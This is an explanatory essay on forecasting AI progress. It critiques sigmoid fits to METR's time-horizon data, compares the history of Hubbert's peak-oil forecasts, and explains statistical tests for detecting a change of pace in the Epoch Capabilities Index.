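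The paper's second model tries to explain why growth looked exponential. On this account, the gains from more data and larger models had levelled off, and a newer technique kept the total rising: training models to reason step by step before they answer. The model multiplies the two contributions:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time, γ1 and γ2 are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability, about two months after the first reasoning model came out, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

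Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which several identical sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Between the first and the last, it keeps growing, but more slowly each time a sigmoid levels off. After the last, it can grow by at most a factor of four.

The theorem doesn't show that the series of improvements is about to end, because it takes the number of sigmoids as given. The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The simplified version also predicts that growth slows after the first inflection point, whereas METR's trend had sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time on the original task suite of 196 days for the whole series and 109 days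 since 2024.

### Squared minutes against logarithms

The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error. The units must be squared minutes, since no horizon in the data exceeds three hours. The square root of the error is the size of a typical miss, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
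| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The last row is a reason to distrust the ranking. The model with two exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost exactly when γ2 is tiny, so its error shouldn't be much larger, yet it is eight times larger. This is probably because the curves were fitted to different targets. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to passes and failures on individual tasks, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimize the error that the table reports. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair.

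The next table uses four of the models to show how much the choice of error measure matters. The exponential has METR's doubling time of 196 days and passes through 74 minutes on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid has its inflection point on that date, a limit of 213 minutes and an initial doubling time of 85 days. Both are close reconstructions of the curves in the paper.

| Model | Measured horizon (minutes) | Exponential | Sigmoid |
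| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 94 | 62 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 92 | 133 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 133 | 170 |

The sigmoid fits much better than the exponential when error is measured in squared minutes, with a mean of 35 against 1,185. It misses GPT-4 by a factor of 18, but that is only five minutes, so it adds little to the mean. When the misses are measured in doublings instead, the exponential fits much better, with a mean squared error of 0.25 against 4.4 for the sigmoid.

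METR's measurement errors support comparing the fits on a logarithmic scale. The 95% interval is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, about a factor of two either way for both. Squaring errors in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the models whose horizons are least certain in minutes. There is a case for giving recent models more weight, since a line fitted to data going back to 2019 can miss a recent change of pace. But the exponential's large errors come from three recent models that did better than it predicted, which is hard to read as evidence of a slowdown.

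Much of the sigmoid's advantage disappears if the exponential is also fitted by minimizing squared error in minutes. METR lists original-suite horizons for eight of the 15 models. On those eight, the mean squared error is about 690 for METR's line, 100 for the best exponential and 50 for the best sigmoid. The best exponential therefore typically misses by about 10 minutes and the best sigmoid by about 7, a trivial difference when the interval around GPT-5's estimate is more than 200 minutes wide.

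Even a lower error on the same data wouldn't settle the dispute. A sigmoid with a very high limit is practically an exponential, so the best sigmoid can never fit worse than the best exponential under the same criterion. Ge and colleagues list in-sample evaluation as a key limitation and note that their models have more parameters than METR's. A better test is to predict data that weren't used to fit the curve, as Epoch AI did when it compared candidate curves for its four capability metrics.

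A LessWrong user, Valentin2026, had used the same statistic to argue for the opposite conclusion. The user fitted METR's data with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and reported a smaller mean squared error than for an exponential. A reply on the forum, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse*, objected to how the user's code did the fitting.

### One missing model

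The 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published its time horizon in December 2025, about seven weeks before the paper came out. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, which reproduces METR's announcement, calls this horizon the highest METR had published. METR doubted the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval, saying it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours.

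Adding Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes, to the eight models above removes the bend. The curve with the smallest squared error in minutes is then a plain exponential with a doubling time of about 140 days, and any sigmoid that bends noticeably fits worse. This supports the paper's more modest aim of showing how fragile such forecasts are, but the claim that the inflection point had passed is equally fragile.

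### The models METR measured next

The table below compares both reconstructed curves with later results. The predictions are for the day METR added each model to its tracker. This slightly favors both curves, because the models came out earlier. Lee gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Date added | Measured horizon | 95% interval | Sigmoid | METR's exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
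| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | 3.3 hours | 4.0 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.5 includes the sigmoid's prediction, so adding that model changes the fit but doesn't refute the curve. Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence against the curve than it looks, because METR changed its task suite between measuring the two models, and the change raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the whole sigmoid by 55% gives a prediction of 4.9 hours for Opus 4.6, almost at the lower end of its interval.

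Mythos Preview is much harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. Even after the adjustment, the curve can never exceed 5.5 hours, and METR's lower bound for the model is about three times that, so the sigmoid could hold only if the bound were badly wrong. Linear growth, which the paper's conclusion mentions as another possibility, fits no better. Horizons rose by 79 minutes in the seven months from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and at that pace would have reached only about four hours by May.

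The two-part model's forecast held up only slightly longer. According to Ge and colleagues, it stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential reaches roughly five hours. The reasoning sigmoid would reach half its limit in June, so it could at most double the horizon after that. If base capability had nearly levelled off by then, as the model assumes, the horizon would stop growing at around nine or ten hours.

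METR's seven-month exponential also failed. It predicted four hours for May, hardly better than the sigmoid. The faster trend since 2023, which METR had published a week before the paper, did well. Its doubling time of 131 days, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new suite, gives about 10 hours for 20 February and 15 hours for 8 May. The new results therefore favour an exponential with a recent starting point, not every exponential fitted to METR's data. A critic could reasonably have called that starting point cherry-picked at the time.

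### The conference version

The paper later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The first version's title was a question, although the heading on its inner pages was already a flat denial. The new abstract describes the work as a position paper and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion.

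The abstract still makes the main claim, that a sigmoid fitted to METR's "current data" has passed its inflection point, and it doesn't mention the later models. The closest it comes to answering critics is a call for better evaluation, which in effect concedes that comparing errors on past data is not enough. METR responds to proposals of a logistic curve on its tracker page, where it says that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing and that early data barely constrain the curve's limit.

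### Alexander's examples

In his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the paper as his main example of a common mistake. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone analyses it.

Alexander gives two older examples. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in many countries they kept falling. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. He concedes that birth rates must stop falling at some point, and that South Korea's may have done so last year.

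These examples show that forecasters can make the same mistake for years, but they don't show how often forecasts of flattening are wrong, because Alexander chose them as famous failures. His essay also includes a trend that did flatten. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. He thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted that stop by working out the limits of the last engine type and seeing that no country would pay for the next one.

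### A trend's age as a forecast

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default for trends that nobody understands well. Under this rule, a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend of age t ends within the next r years only if that share is greater than t / (t + r), so

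P(ends within r years) = r / (t + r)

With t = 7 and r = 2, this gives 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%. The chance reaches 50% at r = 7, so the median forecast is seven more years.

Alexander also says that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, which is a different claim. Under this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. A distribution of the same family (Pareto) with an average of seven years gives a chance of 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, that the trend ends within two years. Treating seven years as the average rather than the median therefore almost doubles that chance.

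The start date matters even more. Alexander mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, as another possible start, which would lower the chance to 18%. But when he explains the rule, he counts from the last time the trend changed. METR's horizons began growing faster around 2024, which would make the current trend about two years old and raise the chance to 50%.

The trend may have changed again since. In a November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A trend that began in October 2025 would have a 65% chance of ending within two years.

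These percentages are probabilities of different claims, and none is the probability of a plateau. "AI keeps improving dramatically" describes a trend that began years ago and could continue through a large slowdown. The trend in "Horizons double every four months" is much younger, and it would end if the doubling time either fell to two months or rose to eight.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. Once a trend has become impressive, people start to argue about whether it will end, and that isn't a random point in its life. The rule also implies that the chance of a trend ending within a year falls as it ages, from 1 in 8 at seven years to 1 in 11 at ten. That is reasonable for a process we know nothing about. But a trend that needs several times more computing power every year could become harder to sustain as it ages.

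Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance and says that a model of the causes is better. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* offers such a model. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. While this training uses a small share of a developer's computing power, the developer can expand it quickly by shifting resources. Once the share is large, the training can grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing power. This predicts a slowdown rather than a plateau. The estimate for Anthropic so far points away from a slowdown, though it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of time horizons.

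### Later bends remain possible

The 2026 results refute the limit and inflection date that Ge and colleagues fitted, but they don't rule out a later inflection. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of trend to results from METR's newer suite, including one with a ceiling. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The standard exponential had a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but that interval is valid only if the growth is exponential.

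The 2026 data also don't refute the argument that progress depends on new breakthroughs. Horizons may have kept rising because reasoning had more room to improve than the fit suggested, or because some other improvement added to it, and METR's chart can't show which. By November, five months after the reasoning curve was supposed to reach its inflection point, Newsroom America was still reporting exponential gains on tasks that a computer can check.

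## Peak oil: what Hubbert's curve got right and wrong

Oil production gives a much longer test of fitted S-curves than METR's data. In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, forecast that US output would peak by about 1970. Output peaked in 1970 and then declined for 38 years. But since 2018 the country has produced more oil every year than it did in 1970.

### A fixed total and a bell-shaped curve

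*Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) treated oil as a fixed stock, because almost no new oil forms in a few thousand years. Yearly output must therefore start at zero and eventually return to zero, and the area under the output curve equals all the oil people ever recover.

Many curves meet these conditions, so Hubbert also needed an estimate of the total, which he adjusted from geologists' surveys to 150 billion barrels for the United States. He drew the future curve by hand on a grid whose rectangles each stood for 25 billion barrels. The area under the whole curve was limited to six rectangles, and past production had already filled just over two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to lie ahead, but a late peak would leave too little oil for the long decline of ageing fields. Almost any curve that fit peaked around 1965. With a total of 200 billion barrels, the peak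 moved only to about 1970.

The extra 50 billion barrels delayed the peak by only five years because growing output uses up oil quickly. Americans took 80 years to produce the first half of the oil they had extracted by the end of 1955, and only 16 years to produce the second half.

Hubbert later gave the curve a formula. Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, dates this to 1959, while Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, dates it to 1982. Cumulative production Q follows a logistic curve whose limit is the total T, so yearly output is

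P = r × Q × (1 − Q/T)

where r is the initial growth rate. Output is low at the start because Q is small, and low at the end because little oil remains. It peaks when Q is half of T, at a height of r × T / 4.

Two of Hubbert's figures are enough to approximate his forecast. In 1955 the United States produced 2.42 billion barrels of oil, which brought its cumulative production to 52.5 billion. For any assumed eventual total, these figures determine the curve's growth rate, r, and therefore the date of the peak.

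| Assumed total (billion barrels) | Initial growth rate | Peak year | Peak output (billion barrels a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 7.1% | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 6.3% | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 5.6% | 1983 | 4.2 |
| 590 | 5.1% | 2001 | 7.5 |

Other experts at the time preferred the larger totals. According to Deming, the US Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels reasonable in 1956. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* quotes a 1962 letter in which Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey called an estimate of 590 billion conservative.

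### American output since the forecast

Meyer (2024), in *About U.S. Oil Production*, reports that US production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day, which is 3.5 billion a year. Hubbert's higher estimate of total recoverable oil had given the right date but too low a peak. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* puts his forecast at around 3 billion barrels a year.

Output fell to 5 million barrels a day in 2008. Then, to extract oil from shale, producers combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing (fracking), which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. Annual production passed the 1970 record in 2018. The US Energy Information Administration reports a record 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025 and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026 in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). The agency's weekly figure reached 14.088 million in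 late November 2026, according to Report.az's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026). Deming calculates that 2019 output was more than 13 times the level on Hubbert's lower curve and more than six times that on his higher one.

Hubbert's totals were too low even without the shale boom. Deming puts cumulative US production at 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021. If output rose evenly between 2008 and 2018, the total at the end of 2008 was about 196 billion. The country was then producing 1.8 billion barrels a year, and at that rate it would have passed Hubbert's higher total of 200 billion within about three years.

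Hubbert therefore got the right date from the wrong total. By the end of 2025 the United States had produced about 258 billion barrels, so 300 billion was a better estimate of the total than 200 billion, but in the table it puts the peak 13 years too late. This is probably because the date depended on the oil that companies could reach over the next 15 years, and not on oil that later techniques would open up. Hubbert similarly thought that better recovery methods developed over the next 10 or 15 years would hardly change the date, though they might slow the decline. His reasoning held for that period, but it gave no reason to expect the decline to be permanent.

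Policy also affected the curve. Between 1957 and 1968 the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated the state's oil industry, kept more than half of Texas's production capacity idle. With different rules, the same oilfields could have peaked at a different time.

### The straight-line version

Dividing the formula for yearly output by Q gives

P/Q = r × (1 − Q/T)

If production follows the curve, plotting P/Q against Q gives a straight line that meets the horizontal axis at T. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* credits this simplified method to *Beyond Oil*, a book by Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell. The method is appealing because it seems to give the total from production figures, without a geological survey.

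The table applies it to the United States. The 2024 output comes from EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*, and the cumulative figures for 1970 and 2008 are based on the assumption that output changed evenly between known years.

| Year | Output, P (billion barrels) | Cumulative production, Q (billion barrels) | P/Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1955 | 2.42 | 52.5 | 4.6% |
| 1970 | 3.5 | 97 | 3.6% |
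| 2008 | 1.8 | 196 | 0.9% |
| 2024 | 4.8 | 253 | 1.9% |

A line through the points for 1955 and 2008 reaches zero at 232 billion barrels. At 97 billion barrels, the total produced by 1970, the line gives a P/Q of 3.5%, almost exactly the actual value. An analyst in 2008 would have seen a pattern that had held for over 50 years and concluded that only 36 billion barrels remained. American producers had extracted that much by 2020. In 2024, when P/Q should have been zero, it was twice as high as in 2008.

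A good fit to Hubbert's curve was never strong evidence for a particular total. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s model* fitted the curve to US data with assumed totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The fits were almost equally good, with r² between 0.9946 and 0.9991.

The straight-line method can also make a region look half empty when it isn't. Suppose a region produces exactly 2 billion barrels every year. When Q is 100 billion, P/Q is 2%, and a year later it is 1.96%. A line through those two points gives a total of about 202 billion, so the region seems to have used about half its oil. When Q reaches 200 billion, the same calculation gives about 402 billion. P/Q falls only because Q keeps growing. An analyst using this method would conclude at every date that the region had just reached its peak. Logistic fits to early data have a similar bias.

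### Forecasts for the world

For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and a peak production rate two and a half times the 1956 rate, which put the peak at about 2000. He noted that the peak would come earlier if the peak rate were higher and later if it were lower.

Others later moved the date of the peak. Deming reports that the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in 1998 that world output would peak shortly after 2000 and then decline irreversibly. Deffeyes put the peak in late 2005. *In Defense of the Hubbert Linearization Method* (Brown and Khebab, 2007) used the straight-line method to argue that the world and Saudi Arabia were probably both already in terminal decline.

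World output was higher in 2018 than when any of these forecasters wrote. Deming puts it at 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018, though the later figure probably includes liquids from natural gas that the earlier one leaves out. Even allowing for that, the world produced over 1,000 billion barrels in those 42 years, most of what Hubbert expected it ever to produce.

### Why the total grew

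The amount of oil that people can recover can change even though the amount in the ground is practically fixed. Hubbert counted oil that producers could extract "by methods now in use", and those methods recovered only about a third of the oil underground. Estimates of recoverable oil were already rising as he wrote. He raised a recent figure for the Middle East from 155 billion barrels to 375 billion after new discoveries, and one for the US land area from 110 billion to 130 billion, partly because recovery had improved.

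Estimates of the total recoverable oil also depend on price. According to the Czech news report *ExxonMobil chce v roce 2027 těžit nejvíc ropy a plynu* (iDNES.cz), ExxonMobil can cover its costs in Guyana and in the shale of the Permian Basin at prices below $35 a barrel. At a much lower price, the company would have no reason to develop such oil, and a forecaster might reasonably leave it out of the total.

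Hubbert's formula has no term for technology or price. It treats r and T as constants, so it can't represent a new method that opens another stock of oil and starts a second curve. This had already happened in Illinois, where output rose after 1905 as geologists found fields by studying surface rocks, then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 explorers began using seismographs, which reveal buried structures, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak about four times the height of the first. Hubbert described both peaks in his 1956 paper and expected a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the whole country.

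Hubbert used Ohio as his example of a region in long decline after a peak in about 1896. The state later had a second peak, and Deming reports that its output in 2019 exceeded its 1890s record.

Production can decline even when a resource isn't running out. Deming cites a study by McCabe, which found that Pennsylvania's anthracite coal output closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve. Plenty of coal remained, but buyers wanted less of it.

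Hubbert correctly predicted the date of peak output 14 years ahead, and the decline he predicted lasted for decades. Deming therefore goes too far in concluding from Hubbert's admission that output could have several peaks that forecasts from a single curve have little or no predictive value. But Hubbert's forecast depended on nobody finding a way to extract a large new stock of oil, and the curve could not show how long that would remain true.

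### Where the curve worked, and Brandt's test

Hubbert's approach has worked best where the geology was well explored and methods changed too little to open up new stocks. The United States between 1970 and 2008 is one example, and the North Sea may be another. Resilience's *A Tale of Four Predictions*, which defends the straight-line method, reports that North Sea output peaked in 1999 and then fell very quickly, even though its producers had much better technology than earlier American ones. That is good evidence that better technology doesn't always prevent a decline.

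The article also cites as compelling evidence that oil production in the North Sea and the 48 contiguous US states peaked when half the estimated total had been produced. This is weaker evidence, because the method assumes that production peaks at half the total. By its 1970 peak, the United States as a whole had produced only about 38% of the oil it had produced by 2025.

Brandt tested the shape of the curve on 139 oil-producing regions, from US states to continents, with data up to 2004. He set aside 16, including Illinois and Ohio, because they had widely separated peaks, erratic output or too little data. For the other 123, he compared a bell curve with two simpler shapes, one that rises and falls in a straight line and one that does so exponentially. All three shapes fell at the same rate as they rose. The bell curve fitted best in 59 regions and each of the others in 26, and no shape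 was clearly best in the remaining 12.

The bell curve did much worse when Brandt added curves that rise and fall at different rates to the comparison. Only 74 regions had enough data after their peaks to be included.

| Shape of the output curve | Best fit with equal rates | Best fit with different rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 5 regions | 14 regions |
| Straight lines | 6 regions | 10 regions |
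| Exponential | 7 regions | 25 regions |

The remaining seven regions had no clear winner. Output typically rose much faster than it fell, with a median growth rate of 7.8% a year and a median decline of 2.6%. In a region with those rates, the peak would come when producers had extracted a quarter of the total instead of half. A forecaster who knew the true total but waited for the halfway point would put the peak about 16 years too late.

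Brandt found almost no relationship between a region's size and how well the curve fits it, although some of Hubbert's followers had argued that it fits large regions better because local irregularities cancel out. He also points out that US output was unusually symmetrical, and that a straight-line rise and fall fitted it extremely well too. Hubbert would probably have won the same praise if he had drawn two straight lines, so his success in 1970 is weak evidence for the bell shape.

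The study has important limits. Brandt fitted past data and did not test whether the curve could predict future output. Many of his 139 regions overlap because he combined smaller ones into larger ones, so they aren't independent tests. He also warned that some of the declines might be temporary. His data end four years before US output began to recover.

### The reply that only conventional oil counts

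Defenders of peak-oil forecasts reply that the forecasts covered only conventional oil. Brandt says Campbell was clear about this, separating conventional oil from heavy and deepwater oil. Economists usually care more about whether substitutes can replace conventional oil, so the two sides often argue as if they were forecasting the same quantity when they aren't.

Hubbert's 1956 paper partly supports this defence. In it, he counted oil shale and tar sands separately from crude oil, and said that other fossil fuels could provide liquid fuel after crude declined. But by "oil shale" he meant rock that producers must heat to make oil. Fracking releases crude oil already in the rock, and official statistics count it as crude. The stronger argument for the defence is that Hubbert's total covered only oil recoverable with the methods of his time.

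A forecast can be defended by narrowing it to one category of oil if the forecaster defined that category in advance and its output can be measured. A forecast that excludes deep-water oil can still be proved wrong, because anyone can check which wells are in deep water. But nobody records how much of today's oil producers could have extracted with the methods of 1956. If "conventional" means only that oil, defenders could attribute every new production record to newer methods, and no production figure could prove the forecast wrong. Hubbert didn't exclude oil from newer methods in Illinois, where he kept the oil found with seismographs on the same curve as the earlier oil.

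Hubbert's US forecast still fails if we leave out Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) gives 11.3 million barrels a day for the rest of the country, more than the whole country produced in 1970. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019) includes liquids from natural gas and finds that output passed its 1970 level in 2014, four years earlier than for crude oil alone.

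A narrower forecast can also be correct without supporting the original warning. Hubbert predicted a growing gap between US demand for oil and gas and the country's ability to produce them. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out". A peak in conventional oil alone doesn't imply a fuel shortage if shale can fill the gap.

### What would be fixed in AI

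The nearest equivalent in AI to Hubbert's total would be a limited input, such as the stock of human-written training text or the computing power that developers can afford. But oil can be burned only once, whereas developers can train many models on the same text and build more computing capacity each year. If an input did run short, existing models would keep their abilities, so capability could level off without falling towards zero as oil output must. AI forecasters also have no equivalent of the geological surveys, because nobody has measured how much capability a given stock of text or computing power can eventually produce. A new training method could raise that amount, much as fracking increased the amount of oil that could be recovered from the same ground.

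## How much data it takes to detect a change of pace

A statistical test can check whether a trend's pace has already changed, although a fitted curve can't show where the trend will level off. How soon the test can detect a change depends on the size of the change, the noise in the scores and the number of new models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about a year of data is enough in good conditions to detect that the pace of progress has halved. Detecting a slowdown of a fifth takes nearly two years in good conditions and can take more than four in realistic ones.

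### A break at a known date

The Chow test checks for a structural break at a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole series, then separate lines to the points before and after the date. Each fit has a residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared gaps between the points and the line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better than chance would explain:

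F = ((RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / 2) / (RSS of two lines / (n − 4))

Here n is the number of points, 2 is the number of extra parameters, and 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines.

In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published with its trend analysis, eleven models set new records between April 2024 and November 2025. A single line fitted to those records rises by 15.9 points a year and has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 26.1. Separate lines for the two calendar years rise by 21.2 points a year in 2024 and 12.6 in 2025, with a combined RSS of 13.3. Progress seems to have slowed by 40%.

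But F is only 3.4, and with so few points it would have to exceed 4.7 to be significant at the 5% level. If the pace had never changed, chance would still produce an F this large nearly 10% of the time. The apparent slowdown also didn't last. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, 12 points above the last record in this series, which was set about ten months earlier. That is again a pace of roughly 15 points a year.

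### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows when a break happened. The sup-F test calculates F for every date except those too close to either end of the series, and uses the largest value. Bai-Perron tests extend the idea to several breaks. They find the dates that best divide the series into two segments, then three, and accept another break only if it improves the fit by more than searching for the best date would by chance.

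The largest of many F values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so it has to pass a higher threshold. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, calculated this threshold for global temperatures from 1970 to 2023. They used a t statistic, which is the difference between the old and new slopes divided by its standard error. For a date fixed in advance, a value of 2.007 is significant at the 5% level. They then simulated 100,000 series without a break and recorded the largest t in each. Only 5% of these exceeded 3.108, so that is the threshold for a date found by searching.

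An analyst who picks the most suspicious date by eye has also searched for the date, and applying the lower threshold does not correct for that search.

### The 2024 break in the ECI

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares models by charging each one for its parameters:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

where k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferable. With 17 points, each extra parameter costs 2.8, so a break has to improve the fit by more than it costs.

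Epoch AI used this criterion on the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one that gave the lowest RSS, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it. Although the break adds two parameters, a date and a second slope, the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI calculated that this makes the model with a break 5.7 times better supported than a single line.

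The evidence for a change of slope is moderate. The published figures imply a t statistic of about 3.2, which chance would produce about 0.7% of the time if Epoch AI had named the date in advance. Allowing for the search over dates raises this to about 4%, according to a rough calculation that assumes independent errors. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the records, the model with a break scored better on BIC about 80% of the time.

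The size and date of the break are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. In the same analysis, Epoch AI dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, after the ECI's date interval ends.

Epoch AI also required the two lines to meet at the break, so its fit couldn't include a sudden jump. If capability jumped when reasoning models arrived, the fit could have treated part of the jump as a steeper slope and placed the break too early. That might explain why the estimated date is five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI also didn't compare the break with a smooth curve, so its result is better evidence that progress sped up than that the speedup began on a particular date.

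### How long a slowdown takes to detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is real. Suppose developers release m leading models a year, their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of s, and the new pace has lasted T years. The variance of a fitted slope is s² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average. For mT evenly spaced dates that sum is about mT × T²/12, so

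variance of the new slope ≈ 12s² / (mT³)

The cube makes time very valuable. Twice as many models halve the variance, but a period twice as long divides it by eight.

For 80% power at the 5% level, the change in slope must be at least 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance and another 0.84 to get there four times out of five. Solving for T gives

T³ ≈ 94s² / (m × change²)

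With s = 2 ECI points and m = 8, a slowdown from 15 points a year takes 0.6 years to detect if progress stops completely, 0.9 years if it falls to 7.5 points a year, and 1.7 years if it falls to 12.

The records in Epoch AI's table support these assumptions. Since April 2024, there have been about 6.5 new records a year, with a scatter of 1.7 points around their trend, and putting those values in the formula gives almost the same answers. But across all 17 records since 2021, the scatter around the two joined lines is 3.3 points, which would raise the waits for the two smaller changes to 1.3 and 2.4 years.

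A test run too soon after a change of pace will usually miss it. With s = 2 and m = 8, a test run six months after progress halved would have only a 19% chance of detecting the change, and it would miss even a complete stop about four times in ten. A finding of "no significant slowdown" after six months is therefore weak evidence that progress is steady.

### What lengthens the wait

These waits assume that the analyst knows the break date, that each model's error is independent of the previous one's, and that leading models keep coming out often. The table shows how the waits change when each assumption is relaxed in turn. The figures for an unknown break date are approximate because they use the two thresholds from Beaulieu and colleagues.

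| Conditions | 15 to 0 points a year | 15 to 7.5 | 15 to 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known date, independent errors, 8 models a year | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Unknown date | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive errors | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 models a year | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| All three problems | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |

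Errors are correlated when a model above the trend tends to be followed by another above it. This is likely in AI because developers often build several releases on the same base model. A correlation of 0.5 roughly triples the variance of the estimated slope. Ignoring the correlation can also produce false breaks in the trend. When Beaulieu and colleagues fitted temperatures as if each year's error were independent, they found changes in 2000 and 2012 that disappeared once they allowed for correlation.

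A plateau could reduce the data available to detect it. The frontier series includes only models that set a record, so it would gain no new points during a plateau. An analyst would have to include leading models that failed to set a record, and would still have to wait through any gap between releases.

The waits in the table are also calculated as if the old pace were known exactly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the pace since April 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year, which implies a standard error of about 1.5. Including this error lengthens the wait in the first row from 0.9 years to 1.1 for a halving of the pace. To detect a fall from 15 to 12 points a year with 80% power, the standard error of the change would have to be below 1.1. The old pace alone contributes about 1.5, so no amount of new data would be enough.

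Requiring the old and new lines to meet lets the test detect a change sooner. If their meeting point is known exactly, the variance of the new slope is a quarter as large and the wait is 37% shorter. But this requirement is risky in AI, because a new method can raise scores suddenly as well as change the pace. A single disappointing model would also count more heavily, because the line could not drop to a new level and continue at the old rate.

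### Forecasting data the curve has not seen

Out-of-sample prediction tests how well a curve predicts later data, whereas BIC and the F tests assess how well it fits data the analyst already has. In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and measured their errors in predicting the rest. It then added one observation to the early part, refitted the curves and repeated this until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window validation. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the next six months.

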